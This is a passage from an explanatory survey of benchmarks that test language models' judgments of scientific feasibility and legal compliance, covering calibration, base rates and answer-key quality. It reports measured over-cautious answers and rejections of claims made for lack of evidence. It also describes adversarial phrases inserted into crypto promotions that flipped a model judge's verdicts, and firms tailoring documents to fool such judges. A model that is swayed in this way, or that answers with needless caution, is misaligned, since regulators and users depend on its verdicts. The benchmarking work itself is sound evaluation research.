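so a system whose explanations all fall in the second-best category scores 0.75. The two scores then combine into their harmonic mean, 2 × correctness × completeness / (correctness + completeness), which is low if either score is low. An explanation of an infeasible claim is complete if it gives one sound reason for failure, whereas an explanation of a feasible claim must cover everything crucial to success. A correct +2 thus takes more argument than a correct −2, just as a plan needs all its conditions to hold and fails if one doesn't.

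### Rejecting a claim for lack of evidence

In *SMART*, Vallurupalli and Ferraro (2026) ran a simplified version of the test on newer, small models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and three sizes of the open model Qwen3. They turned the positive grades into "support" and the negative ones into "refute", which left 183 claims. If they started from the published 197, at most 14 claims had a grade of 0, whereas an even spread across the grades would have given about 39. They scored the models by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on feasible claims and the accuracy on infeasible ones.

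Models often rejected a claim because they knew of nothing to support it. On *SciFact*, an older set of biomedical claims, they did so in 23% to 78% of cases, depending on the model, when reasoning step by step. Rejecting claims for this reason raises scores without requiring any knowledge of the subject. For example, a model that knows the answer to 40% of the claims of each kind and rejects the rest would get 40% of the feasible claims and all of the infeasible ones right, for a balanced accuracy of 70%. If its unsupported rejections earned no credit, it would score 40%.

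To measure the effect, Vallurupalli and Ferraro had a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read the reasons behind correct rejections and filter out those that offered no evidence against the claim. This filtering lowered balanced accuracy after step-by-step reasoning by 3.5% to 46.3%. Scores fell further for smaller models, and further on *SFBench* than on *SciFact*. The problem was reduced but not removed when models wrote pairs of opposing statements, kept the ones they judged true and reasoned from those.

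The prompt required models to answer no if current scientific knowledge did not support the claim, so a model with no information supporting it was arguably following instructions when it rejected the claim. The filter also worked in only one direction, so a model that accepted a feasible claim for no good reason kept its credit. Still, the result matters for anyone who treats a model's "infeasible" as a finding about chemistry, because it may mean only that the model lacks supporting information. These were small models, and the strongest systems of 2026 may reject claims for this reason much less often.

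### DARPA's timed contests

DARPA's call for proposals *Scientific Feasibility (SciFy)* (2024) laid out a 32-month programme with evaluations in materials science after 12 months, artificial intelligence after 22 and quantum computing after 32. Systems were to agree with experts at a weighted kappa of at least 0.4 in the first evaluation, 0.6 in the second and 0.8 in the third, and to beat the best existing AI method each time. They were also to break claims into parts, with a combined score for correctness and completeness of 80%, 90% and 95% respectively.

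Reaching the last goal depends as much on the experts as on the systems. Under the assumptions above, a system that reported the profession's shared opinion perfectly could reach 0.8 only if two experts agreed at 0.67 or better. The materials scientists behind *SFBench* passed that mark only after revising their claims, though the comparison is rough because *SFBench* uses a variant of kappa for several raters. DARPA scheduled quantum computing last because it considered the subject more complex. Some claims will also be harder to agree on than others. DARPA contrasts the claim that steel keeps its structure up to 400°C with the claim that intelligent mines can tell soldiers from civilians. Experts can settle the first by heating steel in a furnace, but to judge the second they must decide how many mistakes a mine can make and still count as telling the two apart.

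Teams in the first round had 48 hours, according to Scientific American's *DARPA's AI is built to call BS on wild weapons claims* (May 2026). One claim was that fluorine-containing additives in a liquid electrolyte let lithium-ion batteries run at up to 10 volts. Ordinary lithium-ion cells charge to a little over 4 volts. All the teams reached DARPA's goal of "moderate" agreement with the human experts. "Moderate" commonly means a kappa between 0.41 and 0.60, so the best systems may have come close to the 0.56 that the *SFBench* specialists had with each other on first reading, or fallen well short of it.

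At the time, DARPA was still collating the official figures and evaluating the round on artificial intelligence, and the quantum round had not started. DARPA's web page on the programme, *SciFy*, describes the three rounds but gives no scores.

Clayton Kerce, who leads the Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI) team, told Scientific American that experts changed their assessment 19% of the time after seeing the AI analysis. This is a competitor's recollection, and the article doesn't report how many of the changes were improvements. An expert may change a grade because the system found a paper the expert had missed, or because a long and fluent argument was persuasive. If experts moved towards a system's verdict and DARPA counted the revised grades, measured agreement would also rise without the system getting better at chemistry.

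GTRI's *Assessing Scientific Claims* (2026) describes how Kerce's system, FARSCAPE, scores a claim's feasibility. The software first splits the claim into smaller claims that agents can assess separately. Up to 16 agents work at once, searching the literature, checking the claim against established physics or building a formal chain of reasoning. A main agent then compares their findings, tries to resolve contradictions, rechecks the evidence and combines it into a score from "highly infeasible" to "highly feasible". A human analyst can challenge or redirect the agents along the way. The output lists the main sources and the questions the system could not resolve.

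Splitting a claim into parts works best when one failed part is enough to refute it. In an example Scientific American gives in connection with another team, from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, a country claims to have armour made of a self-repairing material. The armour has to stay solid in both the tropics and the Arctic, so a simulation showing that the material melts on a hot day would refute the claim. Confirming a claim is harder because small doubts about the parts compound, yet a main agent that saw sixteen favourable reports might still rate the claim "highly feasible".

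GTRI says that FARSCAPE gives its answers as probabilities and was a top performer in the first round, in which teams analysed more than 200 problems. GTRI publishes no kappa and no comparison of those probabilities with outcomes. An extension to FARSCAPE can rerun an assessment daily, weekly or monthly and can update only the part that a new discovery affects, which should help keep verdicts up to date.

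At DARPA's request, GTRI is also helping to build Tech Council in a Box, a tool that the agency's staff would use to screen technical proposals. It would add outside context, flag technical risks and earlier work, and suggest questions that a programme manager might ask, but a person would make the decision. Unlike the claims in the contest, the proposals are not deliberately balanced between good and bad.

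### Published results as the answer key

Jansen and colleagues had a similar use in mind for *Matter-of-Fact*. Language models can produce thousands of scientific hypotheses cheaply, but testing them all would be expensive, so a system that could discard the infeasible ones would save money.

The 8,400 claims come from 500 papers posted on a preprint server since January 2022, divided equally among superconductors, semiconductors, batteries and aerospace materials. A language model read the full text of each paper and wrote claims in pairs, one true and one false. It was told to avoid wording that would give the false claim away, such as "does not", and to avoid claims that were merely unsupported. Papers from 2022 and 2023 supplied claims for developing systems, and papers from 2024 to April 2025 supplied 4,400 for testing.

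A materials scientist checked 100 of the test claims against their source papers and agreed with the model's labels in 93% of cases. This rose to 99% after the scientist read the model's explanations, which usually pointed to evidence the scientist had missed in the paper. Costello and colleagues object that the scientist was a generalist. More fundamentally, the scientist had the papers in hand, so the check shows that the labels match the papers but not whether a specialist could have predicted the results beforehand. Jansen and colleagues take it to suggest that nearly all the claims are solvable, but *Matter-of-Fact* includes no human score on predicting the results.

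The models had to predict the results without seeing the papers. Jansen and colleagues tested GPT-4o-mini, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which newer models have since overtaken. Their training text ended between September 2023 and October 2024. Accuracy ranged from 58% to 72%, against 50% for guessing. The table shows three of the methods they tried. In the first, the model reasoned step by step. In the second, it also saw 20 solved examples, and in the third it saw the examples and passages from papers older than the claim's source. The last column, calculated from the two before it, gives the share of all claims that the model accepted. Since half the claims were true, an unbiased model would accept about 50%.

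| Model and method | Accuracy | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | All claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, reasoning only | 65% | 89% | 40% | 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini, examples | 66% | 58% | 75% | 42% |
| GPT-4o-mini, examples and search | 68% | 82% | 55% | 64% |
| o4-mini, reasoning only | 58% | 62% | 54% | 54% |
| o4-mini, examples | 71% | 71% | 70% | 51% |
| o4-mini, examples and search | 71% | 60% | 82% | 39% |
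| Claude Sonnet 3.7, reasoning only | 70% | 79% | 61% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, examples | 72% | 87% | 56% | 66% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, examples and search | 71% | 64% | 77% | 44% |

Without solved examples, GPT-4o-mini accepted three claims in four. With twenty, it accepted fewer than half, though its accuracy rose only from 65% to 66%. The same examples made Claude Sonnet 3.7 accept more claims. Search made Claude and o4-mini reject more claims and moved GPT-4o-mini back towards acceptance. On this evidence, how readily a model accepts claims as feasible depends on the prompt as well as the model, so a company that rewrites its prompt should measure the acceptance rate again.

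Models scored 8 to 19 points lower on claims with numbers than on claims without them, depending on the model and method. With reasoning alone, o4-mini got 47% of the numerical claims right, slightly worse than a coin toss. Writing and running a short program for each claim did not help with these. Claude's accuracy was 63% with code and 72% with examples alone, and using code raised the cost from $44 to $173 per thousand claims. Each program was limited to one attempt and ten minutes, which is very little for simulating a material.

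### What a filter would pass on

An accuracy of about 70% may be less useful for screening than it looks, because most hypotheses in a real stream are false. Jansen and colleagues consider a case in which only 1% are true, and estimate that their best system could find 60% of the true hypotheses while cutting the cost of experiments by 80%. Those figures match o4-mini with search, which accepted 60% of true claims and 18% of false ones.

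Out of 10,000 hypotheses, 100 would be true and 9,900 false. The filter would pass 60 of the true ones and about 1,780 of the false, so about 3% of what it recommended would work. Claude with examples, the most accurate system in the test, would pass 87 true hypotheses and about 4,360 false ones, so about 2% would work. Claude would find more of the discoveries, but the first filter would save more money. A laboratory can't decide which one to prefer from overall accuracy alone.

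The same figures show how a model that is calibrated on a balanced test can be miscalibrated in use. On the test, where half the claims are true, o4-mini's acceptances were right 77% of the time, since 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.18) = 0.77. If it attached 77% confidence to each acceptance, it would be perfectly calibrated on those claims. In the stream where 1% are true, that confidence would be about 74 points too high, even though the model would be just as good at telling true claims from false ones. A tool for screening research proposals would have the same problem, so the people running it would first have to estimate what share of the proposals is sound.

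### Judgment before and after publication

Jansen and colleagues also let the models search without a date limit, so they could find the source paper or later papers that cite it. Accuracy rose from 71% to 90% for o4-mini and from 71% to 87% for Claude Sonnet 3.7. GPT-4o-mini improved less, from 68% to 76%. When given the source paper, o4-mini reached 96%, and Claude reached 100% on a smaller sample.

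The two stronger models scored 16 to 19 points higher when they could look up a result than when they had to predict it. People who use a model with web search mostly see it look up results, because most of the questions they can check have published answers. An engineer who has seen a model get nine out of ten such questions right may reasonably trust it with another, but if the new question concerns an untried additive, 70% would be a better estimate of these models' accuracy.

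Models might also have remembered results from training, despite the date limit. To check, Jansen and colleagues compared each model's accuracy on claims from papers written before and after its training text ended. The differences were about one percentage point or less, so memory seems to have played little part. A model trained on text from 2026 may have read every source paper in the set, which would leave no later claims to compare. *SFBench* avoided this problem by using new claims, but those claims and their grades are now online, where developers may collect them for training future models.

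### What each answer key can establish

Expert verdicts and published results provide different information about a plan. Specialists can grade a proposal that nobody has tried, as with the company's additive, and explain the grade. But their grade is an opinion, and a model trained on the same textbooks and journals may share their mistakes. Scoring the model by its agreement with experts counts a shared mistake as a success. It would also count a correct answer as an error if the model predicted that an alloy would superconduct and the experts wrongly expected that it wouldn't.

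Published results depend less on opinion because they come from experiments or simulations. However, they cover only work that someone chose to do and publish, and some papers are wrong. The answer key is less reliable for claims it marks false, because a skilled team might still achieve a result that the paper did not report. A model that accepts such a claim is wrong under the rules of *Matter-of-Fact*, even though the specialists in *SFBench* might rate the same claim +2.

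Researchers can test calibration directly against published results, since each claim is labelled true or false. Jansen and colleagues asked models only for verdicts and explanations, so this test would need new runs in which models also state probabilities. Because half the claims in the set are true, the results might not apply to sets with a different proportion.

To check the grades in *SFBench*, a laboratory would have to try some of the claims. If it tried 40 of those graded +2 and 38 worked, the grade's 95% confidence would look about right. Failures would be harder to interpret. One success is enough to prove a claim feasible, but the definition of feasibility allows for a skilled team with plenty of resources, so a failure may only show that the laboratory lacked the skill or resources.

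## Tests of compliance with broadly worded legal standards

The European Union's AI Act requires companies' training data to be representative enough, and only a regulator or a court can settle whether a company has met that standard. No court had interpreted the Act when *AIReg-Bench* appeared, so *AIReg-Bench* uses the opinions of people with legal training as its answer key. A later test of British financial rules used no lawyers. Instead, a model wrote each case to fit a verdict fixed in advance.

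### Documents for fictional systems

AI companies rarely publish the technical documents meant to prove their compliance, and paying experts to write new ones is expensive. For *AIReg-Bench*, researchers at three universities therefore had a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, write 120 excerpts. The model first invented AI systems for eight uses that the Act treats as high-risk: road traffic safety, gas supply, assessing students, exam proctoring, recruitment, dismissal, emergency dispatch and credit scoring. It then read a system's description and one article of the Act, and proposed subtle ways the system could violate that article. Finally, it wrote the matching part of the maker's documentation, with instructions to describe the facts without judging whether they were lawful. The researchers steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a violation.

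Each excerpt concerns one of five articles: Article 9 on risk management, Article 10 on data quality and governance, Article 12 on record keeping, Article 14 on human oversight, or Article 15 on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

Two qualified attorneys, three law graduates and a law student judged the excerpts. All six listed regulation as a specialism, but only two listed AI regulation. Each excerpt went to three of the six, who scored it from 1 (very low probability of compliance) to 5 (very high) and explained their scores in writing. They did not see the instructions that had steered GPT-4.1 mini. Of their 360 scores, 111 were fives and 141 were ones or twos. They also rated how realistic the excerpts were, with a median of 4 out of 5.

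### The SafeRoute excerpt

SafeRoute Traffic Monitor is a fictional system that predicts road hazards for city traffic centres. GPT-4.1 mini was instructed to make the system violate Article 10. According to the documentation, most of the training data came from wealthy central districts. Outlying areas had about 35% of the road network but supplied less than 12% of the incident reports, and the system's risk scores for incidents there were 17% lower on average. The maker had noticed the problem and given the data from these areas more weight. It had also tried synthetic data, which did not work well enough, and put warnings in the operating documents.

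One annotator gave the excerpt a 2, mainly because the maker had treated wealthy districts as stand-ins for places known to be different. Article 10 has few bright-line requirements, so this annotator was unsure how bad a system must be to deserve a 1, the lowest score, and did not give one. The other two annotators gave the excerpt a 3. One complained that the documentation did not report the effects of the corrections, and the other thought warning users was not a sufficient remedy.

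Gemini 2.5 Pro also gave it a 3, which equals the annotators' median. Its explanation, close to theirs, was that the maker had followed the required procedure by finding, measuring and documenting the bias, but had not fixed it. Neither explanation specified how much imbalance the Act tolerates, which is what the maker would most need to know. An instruction to write a violation also does not guarantee one, since two of the three annotators still saw a moderate probability of compliance.

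### Agreement with the median lawyer

The researchers gave all 120 excerpts to ten models, most of which have since been replaced by newer versions. The models saw the same documents as the annotators but could not look anything up. In the table, kappa is the quadratic weighted kappa between a model's scores and the median of the three annotators' scores. The average error is the average absolute difference from that median, in points. The lean is the average signed difference, so a positive number means that the model judged systems more compliant than the annotators did.

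| Model | Kappa | Average error | Lean | Scored above the median | Scored below the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.863 | 0.458 | −0.225 | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0.849 | 0.450 | −0.067 | 16.7% | 25.8% |
| Grok 4 | 0.829 | 0.475 | +0.242 | 30.8% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.775 | 0.558 | +0.458 | 42.5% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.772 | 0.600 | −0.150 | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 0.730 | 0.592 | +0.492 | 42.5% | 4.2% |
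| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.729 | 0.625 | −0.108 | 22.5% | 35.8% |
| o3 | 0.723 | 0.658 | −0.192 | 20.8% | 40.8% |
| Gemma 3 | 0.696 | 0.692 | +0.258 | 39.2% | 20.8% |
| o3 mini | 0.624 | 0.775 | +0.742 | 54.2% | 1.7% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest kappa and came within one point of the median on all but seven excerpts, while GPT-5 had a slightly smaller average error. The models had no common bias, since five leaned towards "compliant" and five leaned the other way, but the largest leans were all towards "compliant". A company that relied on o3 mini would often get a more favourable assessment of its documents than a lawyer would give, and almost never a less favourable one.

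A stricter prompt did not fix this. When the researchers told GPT-4o to be critical and "harsh but fair", its lean fell from +0.458 to +0.125, but its average error rose from 0.558 to 0.642. The model became harsher without getting better at identifying which systems deserved it. Removing the text of the article from the prompt lowered GPT-4o's kappa to 0.654, so including the current law in a question should help even if the model already knows the Act.

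The annotators agreed with one another less closely (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.651) than the best models agreed with the median, but the two measures are not directly comparable because taking the median of three opinions removes some of each person's error. Under the assumptions made earlier for the materials scientists, a fourth lawyer would have a kappa of roughly 0.72 with the median, and a system that matched the profession's shared opinion perfectly would have about 0.89. Eight of the ten models reach 0.72, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is not far below 0.89.

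The researchers also compared models with annotators more directly, using 60 excerpts. For each of the three annotators in turn, they checked whether a model's scores were closer to the other two annotators' scores than that annotator's were. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed as a substitute for all three annotators, GPT-5 and Grok 4 passed for two, and the other seven models passed for none. The test was strict enough that GPT-4o failed even though it did at least as well as the person it would replace about 79% of the time.

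### Disagreement behind a median

Suppose three lawyers score one document 2, 4 and 5, and another 4, 4 and 4. Both medians are 4, so a model that answers 4 for each document has no error, even though one lawyer thinks the first document probably breaks the law.

In a more extreme case from *AIReg-Bench*, the annotators scored one credit-scoring system 1, 5 and 5 under Article 9, for a median of 5. The scale has no percentages, but suppose that its five grades mean 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The chance of compliance is then 90% by the median and 63% by the average of the three opinions. A company that needs a chance above 80% would launch if it used the median but not if it used the average.

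Some of the disagreement arose because some annotators were stricter than others. One leaned 0.92 points towards non-compliance and another 0.60 points towards compliance. Leaving both out would raise alpha to 0.786, but the researchers kept them to avoid choosing their data after seeing it. A document's place in the answer key therefore depends partly on which three people read it.

### What a probability of compliance could predict

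Without a ruling, it isn't obvious which outcome a stated probability of compliance should match. One option is the verdict of a particular lawyer, such as the company's counsel, who should then approve about 70% of the documents to which the model gives a 70% chance of approval. This is easy to check, and useful if counsel has the final say, but the model's probabilities would reflect counsel's strictness as well as counsel's knowledge. The strictest and most lenient annotators were about 1.5 points apart on a five-point scale, so a model calibrated to one would be badly calibrated to the other.

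A model could instead predict the share of lawyers who would approve, with scores of 4 and 5 counting as approval. That share is two thirds for the document with scores of 2, 4 and 5, and 1 for the document with three fours. On the disputed document, a model's Brier score, averaged over the three lawyers, is 0.33 if it predicts 1 and a better (lower) 0.22 if it predicts two thirds. A model therefore scores better against individual opinions when it reports disagreement, which it can ignore and still get full marks against the median.

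Three opinions are too few to measure accurately the share of lawyers who would approve a document. If 80% of all lawyers would approve it, three picked at random would all approve it 51% of the time, which would hide the disagreement. The share can also make an uncertain case look like a clear rejection. Three scores of 3 would count as unanimous rejection, even though each lawyer thought compliance moderately likely.

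The company usually wants to know what the regulator will decide. If the model predicts this with well-calibrated probabilities, the regulator will clear about 80% of the documents to which the model gives an 80% chance of clearance. The question must specify whether it assumes an inspection, because regulators inspect only some products. If a product has a 5% chance of inspection and a 40% chance of failing one, the chance of an adverse finding is 2%. A model could correctly predict that the company will probably avoid an adverse finding and still give no useful guidance on whether the product is lawful.

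Officials and judges may also respond to things other than the law. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) had GPT-4o decide a simulated war-crimes appeal from an earlier experiment with 31 US federal judges. The experiment varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent. GPT-4o's decisions depended strongly on precedent but not on sympathy. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* explains that scholars call judges "formalist" if they strictly follow rules and "realist" if they also consider fairness or sympathy. A formalist model could therefore read the law correctly but still be bad at predicting what a realist judge will decide.

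Some legal standards depend on what ordinary people think. *The Silicon Reasonable Person* (Arbel, 2025) examines whether AI can predict how they judge reasonableness. A model calibrated to lawyers' judgments might predict a jury's poorly.

### Financial promotions with a chosen verdict

*AIReg-Bench* collected grades rather than numerical probabilities, so it cannot measure calibration. *A Four-Axis Trustworthiness Benchmark for LLM-as-Judge in Principle-Based Regulation* (Sarkar, 2026) measured calibration using advertisements for cryptoassets and two duties set by Britain's Financial Conduct Authority. One requires promotions to be "fair, clear and not misleading". The other, the Consumer Duty, requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

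The test measures accuracy, which is the share of correct verdicts, and calibration, using expected calibration error (ECE). It also measures whether accuracy holds when scenarios are reworded (paraphrase robustness) and when phrases meant to reverse the verdict are added (adversarial robustness). The 168 scenarios consist of 100 originals, 30 paraphrases, 28 manipulated texts and 10 borderline cases.

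No lawyer labelled the scenarios. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote each one from one of 22 summaries of public regulatory material, and the correct answer was whichever it had been told to write, compliant or non-compliant. Sarkar fixed the marking criteria publicly before scoring, which prevents later adjustment but does not make the labels right. The SafeRoute excerpt shows the risk of taking labels from instructions, because the instructions called for a clear violation and not all the lawyers saw one. The main model tested was also gpt-oss-120b, so it may have been recognising its own way of writing a non-compliant advertisement.

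On the original scenarios, its accuracy was 96% for "fair, clear and not misleading" and 74% for the Consumer Duty. But its AUROC on the Consumer Duty was 0.98, which means it ranked nearly all the compliant promotions above the non-compliant ones. Most of its mistakes came from setting the threshold between them in the wrong place.

Its stated confidence was poor at first, with an ECE of 0.22 to 0.27, because it gave probabilities that were too close to 0 or 1. Sarkar corrected them with Platt scaling, which turns a raw score r into

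s = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·r + b))

and chooses the constants a and b to fit cases with known answers. Twenty scenarios were enough to bring ECE on the remaining ones down to 0.04 for "fair, clear and not misleading" and 0.10 for the Consumer Duty. Each of those figures rests on at most about 40 scenarios, so they are rough. A company would also need 20 cases with trustworthy answers before it could apply the method, and under a new law it may have none.

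The manipulated texts were non-compliant promotions with reassuring phrases added, such as "Client can absorb a total loss", or compliant ones with damaging phrases added. The model's accuracy remained high on "fair, clear and not misleading", at 92%, but fell to 27% on the Consumer Duty. At 27% accuracy, any model that is at least 50% confident in each verdict is overconfident by at least 23 points, even if it is well calibrated on ordinary promotions.

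The set-up may explain part of the failure. The inserted phrases came from a list in the model's prompt that gave them as examples of compliance or non-compliance. A model that reads only the advertisement also can't tell whether the client can really absorb a total loss. If that claim were true, it would count in the firm's favour. The failure still matters in practice to regulators, because firms write their own documents. *AIReg-Bench* warns that AI companies could likewise tailor their documentation to get a favourable judgment from a model.

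Sarkar argues that the weakness is in the model, not the scenarios, because a model from another family, kimi-k2.6, gave different verdicts. On the manipulated Consumer Duty texts, kappa between the two models was 0.16. But ambiguous or mislabelled scenarios could also make two models disagree. Their kappa on the original Consumer Duty scenarios was only 0.49, compared with 0.85 on the originals for the other duty, so they already disagreed more about the Consumer Duty before any phrase was added.

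Another setup reduced the use of gpt-oss-120b by having a simple keyword counter judge the promotions first and pass on only the cases where its confidence was low. This setup got every manipulated promotion wrong under the "fair, clear and not misleading" standard. The added keywords raised the counter's confidence, so it did not pass these cases to gpt-oss-120b, which was the better judge.

### Newer models and the reluctance to say no

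Newer systems answer questions about the AI Act well. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tested eight systems on 110 open-ended questions about the Act, marking each answer against up to five criteria. GPT-5.5 met every criterion on 89% of the questions, whether it searched the web or read retrieved excerpts of the Act. The best of five specialist products did so on 90%. A regulatory consultancy produced the test, and its staff wrote most of the questions and reference answers.

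In a harder version, a simulated user replied that the answer might contain hallucinations and asked the system to think again. GPT-5.5 with web search dropped from 89% to 85%, while an older search-based model improved from 71% to 77%. When the first answer was weak, the challenge seems to have helped by giving the model a second attempt.

The questions that systems failed most often tested how confidently they answered. One asks whether an AI system is high-risk if it only structures or removes duplicate information for a use on the Act's high-risk list. The answer key required a clear "no", but systems tended to answer "not necessarily" and failed 45 of 48 gradings. Virgolin and colleagues accept that this may partly reflect the annotator's preference. There is also a legal argument for "not necessarily", because the Act exempts narrow procedural tasks like this one but does not exempt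 systems that profile people. Requiring a flat "no" penalises a system for mentioning a condition that could matter.

Excess caution explains at least two other entries among the ten most-failed questions. GPT-5.5 answered that a model for checking whether customers' payment confirmations had arrived by email "would not normally be high-risk", and lost the mark for leaving room for doubt. Another system answered that a company should keep logs that, according to the answer key, it did not need. Other errors understated legal duties. One answer required a provider to correct a risk only if its system was non-compliant, but the key required action either way. None of the systems stated probabilities, so these results don't show whether their caution matched their error rate.

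### Verdicts that expired in July 2026

Virgolin and colleagues fixed their answer key at 1 May 2026. One question asks whether the Act fully applies to a high-risk system that was already on the market before 2 August 2026. The main high-risk duties were due to start on that date, but within three months of the key being fixed, the start date was no longer correct.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties. It is dated 8 July, was published in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect on 27 July. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, sixteen months later than planned. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as medical devices and lifts. The stated reason for the delay is that technical standards, guidance and national authorities were not ready.

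All eight uses in *AIReg-Bench* are on the high-risk list, and all five of its articles are among the postponed duties. Suppose that on 1 September 2026 a company used a model with older training data to assess 100 such systems, and the model classified 40 of them, with 90% confidence, as currently in breach of those articles. All 40 verdicts would be wrong. A change in the law can make every answer of one kind wrong on the same day, so the company could not have foreseen these errors from a good record up to July.

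The model's opinion of the documents could still be sound, because whether SafeRoute's data are representative enough does not depend on when Article 10 takes effect. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU mainly gained time. If so, most judgments about what the duties require will remain useful until 2027. A user can separate the two issues by asking first which duties apply on a given date, and then whether the system would satisfy them.

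The European Union narrowed the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in traffic control or gas supply is high-risk. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, which excludes tools that only improve performance or convenience. A component whose failure would endanger people still counts. SafeRoute would probably remain high-risk because its purpose is to warn of hazards, but a tool that only shortens journeys might not.

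Whether a system must comply also depends on its launch date. A company that lawfully sells the first unit of a credit-scoring system on 1 December 2027 can keep selling that system without meeting the new duties as long as the design does not change significantly, but an identical system first sold a day later must comply from the start. A language model that reads only the technical documentation would give both systems the same verdict.

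Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear, so companies should not plan on another extension. The standards may change more verdicts than the postponement did. A system that meets them will be legally presumed to comply with the Act. If a standard set a minimum share of data for each type of district, lawyers could check SafeRoute's 12% against that minimum, and their scores of 2, 3 and 3 would be out of date.

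## Tests of compliance with detailed rules

Detailed rules leave less room for opinion than the broad duties on which lawyers judged compliance for *AIReg-Bench*, so a test of detailed rules could have a more reliable answer key. But producing that key means applying hundreds of conditions to thousands of documents, and several test builders have used language models for part of that work.

### Accounting disclosures

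The International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS) set out what companies must disclose in their accounts, and auditors check the accounts against hundreds of requirements. Akasukpe, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *IFRS Compliance Verification*, built a test from 18 of these standards and 329 audited annual statements, mostly from small and medium-sized Canadian companies. They split the standards and statements into paragraphs, drew 4,000 disclosure paragraphs at random, and used software to match each with the five requirements closest in wording. They later dropped two of the resulting 20,000 pairs.

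GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced, judged every pair of paragraph and requirement. The answer was "yes" if the paragraph satisfied every part of the requirement, "no" if any part was missing, and "not applicable" if the requirement was irrelevant to the paragraph, such as a rule on leases paired with a paragraph about revenue. A company may still have complied when the answer was "no", because the missing information may be elsewhere in its accounts.

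The models also rated their confidence in each of the three answers from 0 to 1. They rated the answers separately, so the researchers rescaled the ratings to add up to 1. In the prompt, the researchers told each model that it was an auditor with "perfect knowledge" of the standards, which may have encouraged high ratings.

All three models agreed on 11,161 pairs, and the researchers used the shared answer as the label without a human check. Three junior analysts labelled the other 8,837 without seeing the models' answers, and two senior specialists settled difficult cases. Most of these pairs had only one analyst. On 161 pairs that all three analysts labelled, two analysts agreed 66% of the time on average, though this sample included the pairs on which each model had given a different answer.

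The table shows results on the disputed pairs. Kappa here counts every disagreement equally, since the three answers have no order.

| Method | Accuracy | Kappa | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.3% | 0.019 | 0.811 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 67.2% | 0.256 | 0.211 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.7% | 0.278 | 0.215 |
| Average of the three models' probabilities | 64.2% | 0.255 | 0.290 |
| Alternating method, described below | 64.7% | 0.245 | 0.292 |
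| Classifier trained on the analysts' labels | 82.4% | 0.556 | 0.068 |

GPT-4.1 answered "no" to 95.5% of the disputed pairs. Its accuracy was 18%, and its average confidence was about 99% if it was overconfident at every confidence level. The prompt may partly explain these results, because it instructed models to treat any missing disclosure as a failure to comply. A model that followed this instruction literally would answer "no" even when the requirement was irrelevant.

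The analysts chose "not applicable" for 73.9% of the pairs, so a program that always gave that answer would have been slightly more accurate than Gemini. But that program's kappa would be zero, so Gemini did add some information.

These figures make the models look worse than they would on ordinary pairs, because the researchers selected pairs on which at least one model was wrong. On nearly all of them, two models agreed and the third differed, so at most two could be right and the three models' average accuracy could not exceed 67%. It was 53%. This selection would probably make even well-calibrated models look overconfident. On the full set, accuracy was at most about 88% for Gemini, 86% for Claude and 64% for GPT-4.1. Those figures assume that all the unanimous labels are correct, and some may be wrong.

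### Adjusting confidence without an answer key

Akasukpe and colleagues also tried to correct the models' confidence without using the analysts' labels. Their method starts with provisional labels and then repeats two steps.

1. It adjusts each model's confidence to fit the current labels as closely as possible. A single number per model, called the temperature, controls the adjustment. A temperature above 1 pulls the three probabilities closer together, and one below 1 pushes them further apart.
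2. It re-estimates the label of each pair. For each answer, it multiplies the three models' adjusted probabilities, then rescales the products to add up to 1.

The new labels go back into the first step, and the process stops when the labels barely change. This took 20 rounds on the 20,000 pairs.

Suppose GPT-4.1 assigns 98% to "no" and 1% to each of the other two answers, while Claude and Gemini both assign 80% to "not applicable", 15% to "no" and 5% to "yes". Before any adjustment, the product of the three models' probabilities is 0.98 × 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.022 for "no" and 0.01 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.0064 for "not applicable". After rescaling, "no" has a 77% chance, so the combined answer follows one very confident model over two moderately confident ones.

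If GPT-4.1 often disagrees with the labels in this way, the first step raises its temperature. In the usual form of the technique, a temperature of 10 means taking the tenth root of each probability and rescaling. This changes GPT-4.1's 98% to 44% and its two 1% figures to 28% each. The chance of "Not applicable" is now 94%. The changed label then counts as further evidence that GPT-4.1 is overconfident.

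The method produced temperatures of 14.4 for GPT-4.1, 5.7 for Gemini and 0.55 for Claude. Measured against the analysts' labels, ECE fell from 0.811 to 0.508 for GPT-4.1 and from 0.215 to 0.123 for Gemini, but rose from 0.211 to 0.276 for Claude. The combined labels were no better than a simple average of the models' probabilities and less accurate than Gemini alone. When the researchers capped the temperature at the conventional limit of 5, accuracy fell to 45.6%.

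Akasukpe and colleagues say that the temperatures rank the models' reliability correctly. But Gemini was more accurate than Claude on the analysts' labels, and their original ECEs were almost equal. Claude probably got the lowest temperature because it agreed most consistently with the other models, which the method could not distinguish from being accurate. Claude matched the majority on at least 88% of pairs for each of the three answers, whereas Gemini matched it on 70% of the pairs where the majority answered "no".

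### Whether models' labels can validate models

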